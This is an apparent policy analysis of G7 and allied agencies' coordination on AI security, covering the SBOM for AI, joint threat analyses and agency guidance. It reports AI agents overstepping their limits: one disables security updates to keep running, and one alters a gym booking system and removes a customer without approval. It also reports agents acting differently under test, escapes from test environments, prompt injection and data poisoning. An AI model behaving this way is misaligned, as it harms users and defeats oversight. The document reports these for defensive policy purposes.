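Work under the Canadian presidency led to two texts. Canada negotiated a statement on quantum-safe encryption, with practical advice for technical managers in medium-sized and large organisations. The Italian and German agencies, ACN and BSI, negotiated the SBOM for AI and completed it during the French presidency, as ANSSI's *G7* (2026) records. The agencies published it in mid-May 2026. The group's main product on AI therefore came from the two G7 countries that have no AI safety institute. Listing the parts of a piece of software is a long-standing cybersecurity practice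 and doesn't require any ability to test frontier models.

ANSSI became chair in January 2026 and hosted the plenary meeting in Paris on 27 May. The agencies agreed on four priorities for the French year: quantum-safe encryption, AI, telecommunications and the security of small and medium-sized businesses. The only new text they are known to have published since then is a call to action on quantum-safe encryption, which ANSSI (2026) and its G7 partners issued by early September. It urged governments to launch national strategies for the transition, according to *G7 Urges Fast-Track on Quantum-Safe Cybersecurity Rules* (Poireault, 2026).

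The agencies also planned an autumn meeting to review progress and finish their work before the United States takes the chair in 2027. They do not appear to have made any outcome public by early December. They may have met and kept the results private, which would be normal for a group that discusses threats, but outsiders can't tell whether the group's work on AI has progressed since May.

### What the agencies said about AI in May

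In the Paris declaration, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group proposed largely different remedies for risks "from and to" advanced AI.

The agencies listed tampering with models, compromised software suppliers and the theft of sensitive data as risks to AI systems. They pointed to their own SBOM for AI and to international standards, including some that are still being written. The hope is that countries will secure models in roughly the same way, so that a company doesn't face seven sets of requirements.

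They expected attackers to use AI to automate more of their work. In response, they proposed applying basic security measures everywhere, modernising old systems and patching the most dangerous flaws first. AI tools that find flaws make this prioritising more urgent, because an organisation that learns of a thousand flaws in a month can't fix them all at once and needs a way to decide which ones attackers are likely to use.

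This advice is sensible, and most of it would apply even without AI. The agencies wrote about what they know how to do. They did not mention AI safety institutes, testing models before release, or any arrangement for warning each other when a test reveals a dangerous new ability. Such a warning is probably the most useful thing an institute could give them, because it might arrive months before attackers have the same ability.

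The wording is also cautious. The agencies write that regulation, policies or guidance can help "as appropriate" and that countries "could look to existing standards on AI security", but they set no deadlines. Some caution was unavoidable because the text had to suit both the EU and the United States.

### The ministers and leaders take up the subject

Two days later, also in Paris, the G7 Digital and Technology Ministers announced discussions that would include members of the International Network and the OECD, the intergovernmental organisation that supports much of the G7's digital work. The discussions were meant to make different frameworks for assessing AI risk easier to compare. If two institutes test the same model with different tools and time limits, one may find it dangerous and the other may not, and a government that sees both results won't know which to act on.

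The ministers also acknowledged the cybersecurity agencies' work and said it had informed their own discussions on AI. But they didn't invite the agencies to the new talks by name or ask what they would need from a model test. As a result, the G7 is linked to the institutes through the digital ministries, while the people who would have to defend networks are in another group.

The G7 digital and technology ministers called their subject "secure AI", but the British government's page for their *G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (2026) lists the same commitments under "AI safety". Britain had removed "safety" from the name of its own AI institute a little over a year earlier. Either label fits, because the ministers covered design flaws, cyber vulnerabilities and misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The loose vocabulary helps governments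 agree on a text, but it is less helpful when they have to decide which officials should carry it out.

The G7 leaders met at Évian from 15 to 17 June. In the global economy section of their statement, they gave finance officials most of the work on frontier AI. Finance ministers and central bank governors were to discuss the opportunities and risks with supervisors, financial institutions and technology companies. The leaders asked the Cyber Expert Group to share more information and identify good practices. They also encouraged "further dialogue between cybersecurity agencies and relevant institutions in existing G7 groups".

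They did not define "relevant institutions". The term could cover AI safety institutes, but central banks and financial supervisors are at least as natural a reading because the rest of their paragraph is about finance. The reference to existing groups more clearly shows that in June the leaders did not want another group.

At Évian, the heads of AI companies also joined the leaders in a working session, for the first time according to *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the session produced no binding results. The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to American models, according to *G7 leaders vow closer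 ties on AI* (techpartner.news, 2026).

### The October statement and the high-level group

The digital ministers met again online on 20 October. They discussed the security of frontier AI among themselves, with the OECD present. Five invited countries joined only for a separate discussion about protecting children online. France published the outcome of the AI discussion as a chair's statement, whereas the May text had been a declaration by all the ministers. A chair's statement is the presidency's account of a discussion, so it can include ideas that the other governments have considered but not accepted.

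According to 春夏冬, France began with the benefits of AI for productivity, public services, science and medicine, and then set out two sources of risk. Some risks come from the models themselves, through cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. Others come from malicious people who use models for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. In May the ministers had written about design flaws but had not mentioned loss of control.

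The ministers then discussed what developers could do to identify, assess and reduce these risks at every stage, including before a model goes on the market. France reported that the members' approaches were converging. It said they needed to coordinate how they identify risks and incidents and share information about them, and that the G7 had a "unique role" in bringing like-minded countries together to do this.

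France proposed to use existing work, in voluntary cooperation with developers and independent experts. Besides the members' own national bodies, it named:

- the International Network
- standards bodies, in particular ISO-IEC at world level and ETSI and CEN-CENELEC in Europe
- the OECD's working party on AI governance
- the Hiroshima reporting framework

The G7 members considered several ways to strengthen coordination through the four existing tracks. One option was a dedicated high-level group that would help the tracks work together, including when a serious and fast-moving development in frontier AI affects several of them at once.

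France did not say who would sit in this group, how often it would meet or who could convene it. The ministers made no decision on 20 October. No G7 government appears to have announced the group's creation by early December, so it should count as a proposal, not a fifth channel.

The statement was still a change from June, when the leaders had wanted more dialogue in their existing groups. The summer's escapes from test environments and the public alarm about AI in several countries by late September may explain why France now wanted a way to bring the tracks together quickly, although France didn't give that reason in its statement.

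### What the structure can do

The G7 has some influence even without formal powers. When the governments of seven large economies publish the same list of what an AI supplier should disclose, buyers can copy it into their contracts. A common position may also influence standards bodies and companies that sell in all seven countries.

A voluntary text cannot require a developer to hand over a model or prevent a member from acting alone. Three days before the Évian summit, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two frontier models on national security grounds. The company shut them down worldwide, including in the other six G7 countries, and according to Bitter gave users no advance notice. The leaders could discuss the order afterwards, but none of the four groups had a procedure that required the US to warn its partners.

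#### Separate tracks

The division into tracks works well for slow technical work. Bank supervisors know more about payment systems than diplomats do, and they can write advice for banks without diplomats' help. The division causes difficulty when an urgent problem involves several groups.

No one in the G7 is clearly responsible for passing a warning from an AI safety institute to the other groups that need it. Suppose an institute finds that an unreleased model can break into the systems of several large banks. The cybersecurity agencies would need to know what kind of flaws the model exploits, and the financial supervisors would need to know which banks are exposed. If a hostile state seemed likely to obtain the model, the foreign ministries would also need to be ready. The institute's nearest contact in the G7 is the digital track, whose new talks are about comparing risk frameworks.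 The cybersecurity agencies have planned two main meetings a year.

In practice, officials would call each other directly. The United States, Britain and Canada could also use the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, but France, Germany, Italy and Japan don't belong to it. The best argument for the high-level group is that it would help most when those four countries might otherwise get information late.

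#### The yearly handover

Each presidency changes the G7's emphasis. Under Canada, the *G7 2025 Industry, Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (2025) was largely about getting businesses to adopt AI. The ministers mentioned the Cybersecurity Working Group once, for its work on connected devices, and did not mention the AI safety institutes. Less than six months later, under France, secure AI was the ministers' first priority and the institutes were included in the talks.

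The presidency was one cause, and another was Anthropic's announcement of Mythos between the two declarations, which any country holding the presidency would have found hard to ignore. But France chose the form of the response, including the talks with the International Network and the option of a high-level group.

Technical projects have survived changes of presidency better than political priorities. ACN and BSI kept negotiating the SBOM for AI when the presidency passed from Canada to France. The Hiroshima reporting framework has lasted through the Italian, Canadian and French presidencies, with the OECD publishing the companies' reports. Organisations outside the presidency managed both projects. Work on quantum-safe encryption also carried over, with France building on a statement that Canada had negotiated.

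The high-level group has no such host. France raised it about ten weeks before the end of its presidency. From January, the United States will have the most say over whether it goes any further, and will also chair the Cybersecurity Working Group. CISA is the obvious agency to do the chairing, but its domestic standing is uncertain.

### The case for keeping it light

The most important reason not to make these groups more formal is that their members disagree about whether to compel developers. The EU can fine developers, while the US administration has ruled out using its testing framework as a licensing system. If the G7 insisted on binding commitments, it would probably lose the United States, where most of the leading models are made.

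Events in November give some support to this view. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), which France and Canada signed in Paris, went further than the G7 texts. The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to publishing the non-sensitive results in a standard format, and to "strict compliance" with safety standards under the oversight of national authorities. Ten companies signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The published list also included the governments of Bahrain, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, but not the other five G7 countries, even though all seven G7 foreign ministers were meeting in Paris that day.

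The list is still open, and a government may stay off it for reasons unrelated to the content, such as lack of time to consult its ministries. Still, the list suggests that G7 members would have struggled to agree on a more demanding text. It also shows that countries that want to go further can do so outside the G7, without forcing the rest to choose between signing and leaving.

Canada has proposed a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before their release. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed the idea with his G7 counterparts in September, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney compared it to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators around the world. Canada's proposed board could give Germany and Italy test results they can't produce themselves.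 It would need specialist staff, secure facilities and access to unreleased models, all of which the British and American institutes have taken years to build up. Governments would also have to agree on what happens when a model does badly in testing.

Using existing bodies avoids most of this. The institutes already test models and the standards organisations already write standards, so the G7 can concentrate on persuading governments to use the results. A new international body would also start with an argument over who designs and leads it, as 春夏冬 points out. Japan has a particular interest in avoiding that argument, because the current approach keeps the Hiroshima process at the centre.

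Informality may also help people speak frankly. A cybersecurity agency risks less by admitting to a failed defence in a closed meeting when the admission can't lead to a finding that its country broke an international commitment.

These arguments are persuasive against a treaty or a G7 testing agency, at least for now. But the G7 could still say which "relevant institutions" it meant and publish a short account of what its cybersecurity agencies achieved in the autumn. The arguments are also weak against the high-level group, which would need little formal structure. It could operate with a named contact in each of the four tracks, an agreed threshold for calling them together and a rule on which test results the institutes may pass on. The rule would be the hardest to settle, because developers often share unreleased models on condition that the findings stay confidential.

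## Joint threat analyses and what they have been used for

A joint threat analysis sets out several agencies' shared view of who might attack what, how, and with what effect. Agencies can write one without showing each other unreleased models or confidential test results, so it is one of the easier things to produce together. The main example on AI is the risk analysis that ANSSI led for the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. Since then, finance officials, a French cybersecurity hub and the Five Eyes agencies have published their own. The organisers of one crisis exercise worked from ANSSI's text, but there is much less evidence that any of these documents changed a government's decisions.

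### Who wrote and signed the 2025 analysis

ANSSI published *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* on 7 February 2025 and updated it six days later. The French version, *Développer la confiance dans l’IA à travers une approche par les risques* (2025), credits five other French bodies with helping to write it. Three of them, Inria, LNE and PEReN, are ANSSI's partners in INESIA. The other two are CNIL, the data protection authority, and AMIAD, the defence ministry's AI agency. ANSSI also consulted unnamed public and private organisations with experience of AI.

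Nineteen foreign agencies from 18 countries co-signed the English version. The Netherlands accounts for the difference, because both its cybersecurity centre and its intelligence service, the AIVD, signed. With France, that makes 19 countries:

- **G7 members:** France, Canada, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom
- **Other EU members:** Estonia, Finland, Greece, Ireland, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia and Slovenia
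- **Others:** India, Norway, Singapore and South Korea

The United States, Japan, Australia and New Zealand did not sign, so only two of the Five Eyes countries did. The signing agencies gave no reason for these absences. A new US administration had taken office less than three weeks earlier, which may explain the American absence but not the others. The agencies still drew on American work, building on the secure development guidelines that CISA and the NCSC had issued in 2023 and recommending NIST's taxonomy of attacks as further reading.

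Most signatories were cybersecurity agencies, though South Korea signed through its intelligence service, Poland through a research institute and Malta through its digital innovation authority. No foreign AI safety institute signed. ANSSI and its partners wrote in a disclaimer that the information was "only intended to contribute to discussions", so signatories agreed with a description of the risks without committing to act on them.

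### The supply chain and the five scenarios

The agencies define an AI system as software that relies on a model built by statistical learning from training data. They see its supply chain as one of the main complications in securing it. The chain has three parts: computing capacity, models and software libraries, and data. A different company may provide each part, and some of these companies take security much more seriously than others. For example, a hospital that wants a tool for reading X-rays might rent computing from a cloud provider, start from a model in a public repository and train it on scans from other hospitals. The hospital may know almost nothing about who built the model, even if it knows a lot about the cloud provider's security.

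From there the agencies set out five risk scenarios.

In the first, attackers use a technical flaw, a badly organised process or a careless employee to break into the infrastructure that hosts or manages the AI system. The agencies describe this route as plausible and critical, and advise organisations to consider it from data collection to the system's retirement.

An attacker can also reach a system through a supplier. The agencies give the example of open-source libraries, which developers often use inside larger software frameworks. A company may therefore depend on a library that nobody there chose or has heard of, and an attack on that library could compromise the whole system.

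In the third scenario, an attack spreads through connected systems, which security specialists call lateralisation. An AI assistant may be able to read email, search databases and start actions in other programs, and an attacker can use prompt injection to reach those systems through the assistant.

Human and organisational failures can happen without an attacker. Staff who trust an automated system too much may not notice when it behaves oddly. Others use public chatbots without telling the IT department, a practice known as shadow AI, and may give away confidential data. The agencies also worry that after years of heavy use, an organisation may no longer have people who could do the work if the AI failed.

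The last scenario is data poisoning that leads a model to give wrong answers. The agencies note that this takes significant effort, partly because developers have become better at resisting it. They consider it particularly dangerous for systems that classify images in health care or physical security. ANSSI's press release on the summit, *Sommet pour l’action sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2025), gives the hypothetical example of a secure warehouse whose cameras have learned to treat anyone wearing a certain colour as harmless. It adds that such an attack would be very complex and need a lot of preparation.

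The 19 countries did not rank these scenarios. ANSSI came closer to a ranking in the press release, which its foreign partners did not sign. The agency judged that conventional attacks remained the most credible ones against AI systems and that AI-specific attacks were less credible in the near future. An organisation with a limited budget needs this judgement more than almost anything else in the analysis, but readers of the joint version have to infer a similar order from its descriptions of one scenario as "plausible and critical" and another as requiring significant effort.

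All five scenarios are harder to handle because many models are opaque. When a model gives a strange answer, investigators may be unable to tell whether somebody attacked it or it made a mistake. ANSSI therefore concluded that organisations should design their systems so that they can operate for a long time without the AI component, because specialists may not be able to determine quickly whether it is safe to use again.

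### The measures, and how one signatory summarised them

The agencies advise an organisation to begin with the task it wants AI to do. The more sensitive the task, the more secure, auditable and explainable the system has to be. The organisation should then decide how much the system may do without human approval, given the risks and the importance of its actions.

The other main measures follow from the scenarios. Mapping every supplier, component and dataset helps against supply chain attacks and poisoned data. Recording the AI system's connections to other systems, and removing those the task doesn't require, limits how far an intruder can get. Continuous monitoring may reveal manipulated answers. Training, including for executives, is meant to reduce human failures.

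An appendix adds self-assessment questions and about forty recommended actions. Some actions are specific, such as checking a model file for tampering before loading it, requiring multi-factor authentication for administrators and preparing a way to work without AI. Others, such as implementing a risk management strategy, would fit almost any security document. The agencies don't say which actions to take first, so a small organisation will find it hard to use the list without help.

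Even the signatories did not all describe the measures in the same way. The joint text advises organisations to "limit" the use of AI to automate critical actions on other systems. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's summary for Canadian readers, *Joint guidance on building trust in artificial intelligence*, instead advises "prohibiting" such use, so a company that read only the summary would have received stricter advice. The summary also lists "long-term loss of control over information systems" where the joint text lists human and organisational failures. The Canadian agency may have worked from an earlier draft.

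### The advice on cyber agencies and AI safety institutes

The agencies also asked policymakers to support research, develop ways to evaluate and certify AI systems, and promote good security practice. They recommended more dialogue between cybersecurity agencies and AI safety institutes, "while clearly defining respective perimeters and responsibilities". "Perimeters" here means the scope of each organisation's work, a common use of the French word *périmètre*.

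The agencies wanted this cooperation to focus on sharing information about new threats and on protecting critical systems. Without an agreed division of work, organisations at risk could get conflicting advice or none.

In the English version, governments are to define responsibilities during the dialogue, whereas in ANSSI's French version closer coordination comes first and will allow the institutions to define their responsibilities. The French order seems more realistic for institutes that were then little more than a year old, because neither side could know in advance where their work would overlap. The foreign partners signed only the English version.

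Neither version proposes where the boundary should run. This may be because countries organise the work differently and many of the signatories' countries had no AI safety institute. All four members of France's INESIA helped to write the analysis, whereas in Britain and Canada the cybersecurity agency signed a recommendation about working with the country's AI institute, which did not sign. The advice has had little visible effect in the G7. Five of the seven countries in its Cybersecurity Working Group had endorsed it in 2025, but the group's declaration of May 2026 does not mention the institutes.

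### Three later analyses

The 2025 signatories excluded attacks carried out with AI because, they said, researchers and other frameworks already covered them well. Later papers give these attacks much more space. The G7 Cyber Expert Group's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (2025) is a five-page statement on the financial sector. Campus Cyber's *Mythos and other frontier models* (2026) appeared in May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos. Campus Cyber is a hub near Paris, initiated by the French state, with more than 250 members from companies, government, research and training. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) is a three-page warning dated 22 June 2026.

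| | G7 Cyber Expert Group, September 2025 | Campus Cyber, May 2026 | Five Eyes cyber security agencies, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Finance ministries, central banks and financial supervisors | Security and IT managers, threat analysts, testers and consultants | Heads of six agencies in five countries |
| Audience | Financial institutions and the authorities that oversee them | Security and IT managers, executive committees, policymakers | Boards and executives in all sectors |
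| Method | Illustrative examples and existing frameworks | Expert judgement and published tests, without access to Mythos | None described |
| Main judgement | AI can strengthen defence, but also amplify attacks and create new targets | The trend matters more than Mythos, and a wave of newly found flaws is coming | AI will transform attack and defence within months |
| Requested action | Review governance, data, monitoring and incident plans | Rehearse mass patching; build European AI and testing capacity | Apply five basic security measures urgently |

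#### The finance group

The finance group's most distinctive concern is concentration. If many banks use the same AI provider, one serious incident there could affect all of them, and the damage would depend on how critical the service was and how easily the banks could replace it. A bank may not see this risk by itself because it doesn't know which providers its competitors depend on, but supervisors can collect that information.

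The group put its advice to banks as questions, such as whether their incident plans covered failures specific to AI and whether they checked where their data came from. It wrote that the statement "does not set guidance or regulatory expectations", but cautious compliance departments will probably prepare answers to the questions anyway.

#### Campus Cyber

Campus Cyber's contributors noted that most information about Mythos came from Anthropic and its partners, and the rest from American and British organisations, including AISI. No independent European expert had verified any of it. The contributors accepted AISI's finding that the model was markedly better at discovering and exploiting flaws, but doubted that outsiders could yet separate the technical facts from Anthropic's marketing.

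Campus Cyber's predictions were firmer than those in the government papers. Experts it consulted thought AI discoveries of unknown flaws could peak within three to six months, followed by smaller waves. It also expected openly available models as capable as Mythos by the end of 2026, "within 6 to 10 months". The date and the range only partly agree, since ten months from publication would be March 2027. The forecasts are still useful because readers can check them. The three-to-six-month period ended in November, the month the NCSC warned about a rise in incidents. But that warning concerned attacks, and Campus Cyber had forecast the discovery of flaws, which should come earlier.

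Campus Cyber proposed that companies hold a two- or three-hour exercise simulating the discovery of about twenty unknown flaws in one critical application. This would show a company who decides which systems to switch off and how much lost business it can bear. For policymakers, the contributors proposed a European facility for testing the cyber abilities of frontier models, more computing power for European AI companies such as Mistral, and strict enforcement of EU law, including limits on selling models that do not comply.

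Some of these proposals would benefit the European cybersecurity industry, which is well represented among Campus Cyber's members. The contributors warned readers about Anthropic's commercial interests, and the same caution applies to their own. The case for a test facility is more convincing because it follows directly from the contributors' admission that independent evidence is lacking.

#### The Five Eyes agency heads

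The leaders of the Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand cybersecurity agencies signed the June warning, as did the acting director of CISA and the head of cybersecurity at the NSA. The United States thus joined a shared public position on AI and cyber risk, but with far fewer countries than had signed in Paris.

The agency heads recommended that organisations expose fewer systems to the internet, patch faster, replace unsupported systems, control who has access, and prepare for incidents. They acknowledged that these actions "are not new". Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* (2026) called the statement light on details.

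The Five Eyes statement's best-known line is that "the timeline is not years, it is months". The agency heads were writing about frontier models transforming both attack and defence, but did not explain what would count as a transformation. The Australian agency's summary, ASD's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), instead used a later, more modest claim that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated in months. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) applied the timeline to the attacks themselves, although the agencies had written that adversaries were already using AI. An executive could reasonably take any of these meanings from the coverage, and each calls for a different budget.

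### Documented and intended uses

#### Designing an exercise

The joint analysis was most clearly used in the crisis exercise of 11 February 2025. ANSSI states in its report on the event, *AI & Cyber* (2025), that the exercise drew on the analysis, and the storyline included a compromised supplier, an attack spreading between systems and poisoned training data. This is good evidence that the analysis's scenarios were concrete enough to work with, but weaker evidence that the analysis influenced the exercise, because ANSSI published it only four days earlier and must have prepared the two together.

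The organisers later released the scenario and materials in English for anyone to use, so other organisations can train with the analysis's scenarios without reading it. This may turn out to be the analysis's most practical effect.

#### Setting priorities

The heads of the partner agencies met alongside the Paris summit and reviewed their current projects and shared priorities. ANSSI listed both the meeting and the analysis among the summit's results but did not report that the analysis changed any of the priorities.

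The signatories recommended mapping the AI supply chain, and two of them, Germany's BSI and Italy's ACN, later negotiated the G7's software bill of materials (SBOM) for AI. That work is consistent with the recommendation, but interest in such lists is older than the analysis, and the agencies may well have started the project without it.

In September 2025, the finance group included ANSSI's analysis in a list of frameworks that financial institutions might consult. The United States and Japan belong to this group, so their finance officials recommended a document that their cybersecurity agencies had not signed. However, the list has eleven entries, and the group did not explain what it took from each.

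#### Warning executives

The Five Eyes agency heads wrote explicitly for boards and executives, and there is some evidence that their warning spread. In the trade press, *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats* (Muncaster, 2026) described it as a rare call to action. In July the law firm Mishcon de Reya explained the warning to its clients in *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026). Another law firm, BCLP, had already done the same for the finance group's statement in *G7 statement on AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), recommending it to legal and compliance staff even though it created no new rules.

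Law firms are a useful channel for the warnings because directors listen to advice about their own liability. But these articles show only that the warnings circulated. None of the agencies appears to have published evidence that companies patched faster or gave their security managers more authority as a result.

Campus Cyber's report had a similar reception. The OECD recorded it in its database of AI incidents, in the entry *French Cybersecurity Sector Warns of AI-Driven Vulnerability Surge* (2026), with a summary that an AI system had written from a news article. Two months later, Campus Cyber wrote in its press release *Reborn* (2026) that the report "is considered" continental Europe's only reference analysis of its kind, but did not name anyone who considered it so.

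#### Briefing ministers

The finance group has the most direct route to ministers because its job is to advise them. The US Treasury describes part of the group's mission as establishing "a shared understanding of the threat landscape". In May 2026 the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G7 (2026) reported that the group was again mapping AI's cyber risks and opportunities, "leveraging past work". That past work is most likely the 2025 statement, though the ministers did not name it.

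The G7 finance ministers said that recent developments in frontier AI had prompted the new effort. Japan's finance minister was more specific at her press conference, linking the agreement to exchange more information to models such as Mythos, according to Mondo Visione's *Discussions On The Second Day Of The G7 Finance Ministers* (2026). Most likely, Mythos got the ministers' attention and the group's earlier work gave their officials a place to start.

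No comparable record exists for the others. The 2025 analysis, which ANSSI presented at a scientific conference before the summit, included advice for policymakers, but no minister is known to have acted on it. Campus Cyber wrote partly for policymakers but did not report any use by them in its July account of the year. Private briefings would leave no public trace, so all four documents could have had more influence than is publicly recorded.

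### The limits of the analyses and the reasons for them

None of the four documents contains much new evidence. ANSSI and its partners described attacks without reporting how often the attacks had occurred or whom they had harmed. The finance group gave examples but no figures. Campus Cyber relied on other people's tests. The Five Eyes agency heads cited nothing, not even AISI's published results on Mythos, which would have supported their case.

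ANSSI and its partners said they wanted to give a wide overview, not an exhaustive list of vulnerabilities, and referred readers to more technical work. ANSSI's head, Vincent Strubel, also wanted a sober discussion, away from what he called merchants of fear and merchants of dreams. That aim is a good reason to avoid dramatic predictions and also to publish numbers, because without them readers cannot easily tell a sober assessment from an alarming one. Secrecy probably explains part of the lack of numbers, especially for the Five Eyes, whose agencies include intelligence services that protect their sources, but it doesn't explain why the analyses use so little public evidence.

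The documents also contain few probabilities, although agencies know how to express them, as the NCSC did in its annual review. Joint texts more often use "could" and "may", which don't commit anyone to an estimate. Nineteen countries would have to agree on each probability, and some have little capacity to make their own estimates. Naming likely attackers is harder still. ANSSI and its partners referred only to "malicious actors" and the Five Eyes agency heads to "adversaries", so the documents largely leave out who might attack, a central part of a threat analysis.

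There were good reasons to keep the joint advice broad. The 2025 signatories asked policymakers to take regional and national contexts into account, and the finance group left its members free to decide what to require of banks. The Five Eyes agency heads argued that cyber risk was no longer purely technical and that leaders were responsible for managing it. An executive can act on "replace unsupported systems" by approving a budget, but would pass a list of configuration settings to the IT department. New Zealand's NCSC explained in *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026) that the agencies issued the joint call because frontier AI can find and exploit flaws at unprecedented speed and scale. It makes sense to repeat old advice with more urgency if attackers move faster but still exploit old weaknesses.

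Broad advice also lasts longer. In February 2025 the agencies could treat attacks carried out with AI as a separate subject that others were covering. By the spring of 2026 these attacks were the main worry of ministers and executives, so the scope of the analysis was out of date after about fifteen months. Its recommendations to limit connections, map suppliers and keep a way of working without AI still applied. Campus Cyber's forecasts were more informative when they appeared, but they went out of date in less than a year.

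CERT-FR (2026), ANSSI's incident response centre, concluded in a paper on generative AI that the threat needs regular reassessment because attackers and organisations are quickly changing how they use the technology. A joint text is difficult to reassess because every signatory may have to approve each change. ANSSI labelled its analysis version 1.0 and joined its partners in calling for the discussion to continue after the summit, but the only update ANSSI lists came within a week of publication.

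## Common technical guidance and the list of an AI system's parts

In technical guidance, agencies tell engineers what to build, restrict or record to prevent the problems described in threat analyses. Cybersecurity agencies have published joint guidance on AI since November 2023, and AI safety institutes have co-written almost none of it. The G7's main contribution is the SBOM for AI, a machine-readable list of the models, datasets, software and other parts of an AI system. Buyers can use it to check quickly whether a newly discovered flaw affects a product. But the list is voluntary, and there is little sign yet that buyers are asking for it.

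### The joint guidance since 2023

| Date | Subject | Authors | AI safety institute among the authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Secure development of AI systems | NCSC and CISA, with more than 20 partner agencies | No |
| April 2024 | Secure deployment | NSA, CISA and FBI, with the Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies | No |
| May 2025 | Security of AI data | NSA, CISA and FBI, with the Australian, British and New Zealand agencies | No |
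| December 2025 | AI in industrial systems | CISA, NSA and FBI, with the Australian, British, Canadian, Dutch, German and New Zealand agencies | No |
| May 2026 | AI agents | The Australian agency, CISA and NSA, with the British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies | No |
| October 2026 | Incidents while developers train and test agents | CAISI, NSA and CISA | Yes, but all three authors are American |

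The table does not list the NSA's AI Security Center (called the Super Intelligence Security Center in the October 2026 guide) as an AI safety institute, because it belongs to an intelligence agency and has a different job from CAISI.

Together, the first three guides cover the life cycle of an AI system. The 2023 guidelines run from design to maintenance and mainly address the companies that build AI systems. The 2024 guide is for organisations that run a model built by someone else, and includes advice on protecting the model's weights and checking the model before use. The 2025 guide covers where a system's data came from, whether anyone has altered it, and whether it still resembles the data the system encounters in use.

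Since then the agencies have written guidance for particular settings. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers the computers that control physical equipment such as dams and water treatment plants. In their risk analysis ten months earlier, ANSSI and its partners had warned about AI linked to industrial equipment and advised organisations to limit such connections. CISA and its eight partners were more specific and gave plant engineers a design to follow. The control network should send its sensor data out to the AI system, which should have no permanent connection back in, so that an intruder who took over the AI would have no standing route to the equipment. The agencies also want operators to be able to switch AI features off and return to conventional automation or manual control.

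The guide to AI agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), followed on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). Agents are AI systems that plan and take actions through other software with little supervision. The guide lists the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) first among its six authoring agencies. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data.

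For example, in one of the agencies' scenarios, a company lets an agent handle purchasing and, for convenience, gives it broad access to the finance system, email and contracts. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses and inherits all of the agent's access. The attacker can now change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because every action appears to come from a trusted agent. To prevent this, the agencies recommend giving the agent only the access its task requires, checking its permissions at every request instead of once at start-up, and issuing credentials that expire when the job is done. They also recommend that a person approve any action that is hard to reverse, and that the system's designers, not the agent, decide which actions those are.

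#### Where the AI safety institutes are missing

The guide to agents covers much more than attacks. The agencies describe an agent that is told to keep a system running for as long as possible and disables security updates because they require a restart. They also warn that agents may behave differently during a test or hide what they can do. AI safety institutes study these problems, but none is a named author of the guide, and its reading list includes nothing from them. The agencies wrote that methods for evaluating agents were still immature and asked practitioners and researchers to improve them, but did not mention that several of their own governments employ people to do this.

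Cybersecurity agencies now apply this advice to incidents that involve no attacker. In August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not approved and the assistant could not undo. ASD (2026) responded the next day by pointing readers to the guide's warnings about agents that pursue a goal in unintended ways.

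The institutes were absent from the 2023 guidelines because the first of them had only just been created. They are most likely absent from the later guides because of the audience. Hospitals, councils and power companies already take security advice from the cybersecurity agencies, and the guide to agents tells them to treat AI security as part of cybersecurity, not as a separate discipline. AI institutes deal mostly with the companies that develop models. The exception is the October guide that CAISI co-wrote, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which fits this pattern because it is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. Staff of the institutes may also have commented on other guides without being listed as authors.

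### From guidance to standards

Guidance mostly lists things an organisation "should" do. A standard states requirements precisely enough for a buyer to put them in a contract and an auditor to check them. Several organisations write standards for AI security, and their work is at different stages.

ETSI, a European standards organisation with members around the world, has made the most progress, and its main standard is the one most directly based on the joint guidance. The British government drew on the 2023 guidelines for its code of practice on AI cybersecurity, published in January 2025. That spring, ETSI based a technical specification on the code, with 13 principles covering a system from design to retirement. It has since turned the specification into a European Standard, EN 304 223. CISA and its partners named the earlier specification among the top technical standards for AI, along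 with an ETSI guide to applying it and a report on securing the data supply chain. ASD's ACSC and its partners now refer readers to the European Standard.

In the United States, NIST finished a set of secure development practices for generative AI in July 2024. In December 2025, it published a preliminary draft of a profile that applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It has also been working on sets of security controls for particular uses, including agents. These are all voluntary for companies.

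In 2023, the international bodies ISO and IEC published a standard for managing AI within an organisation. Their guidance on security threats specific to AI, ISO/IEC 27090, was still a draft in 2025. CEN and CENELEC, which write European standards to support the AI Act, were also still drafting their cybersecurity standard at the end of 2025, having missed the European Commission's April deadline. Companies that follow a standard the Commission has formally recognised are presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. Until the cybersecurity standard is recognised, they have to work out for themselves how to meet the Act's general cybersecurity requirements.

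CISA and its partners warned that the finished international AI standards broadly suit office IT, so a power plant operator has to judge which parts apply.

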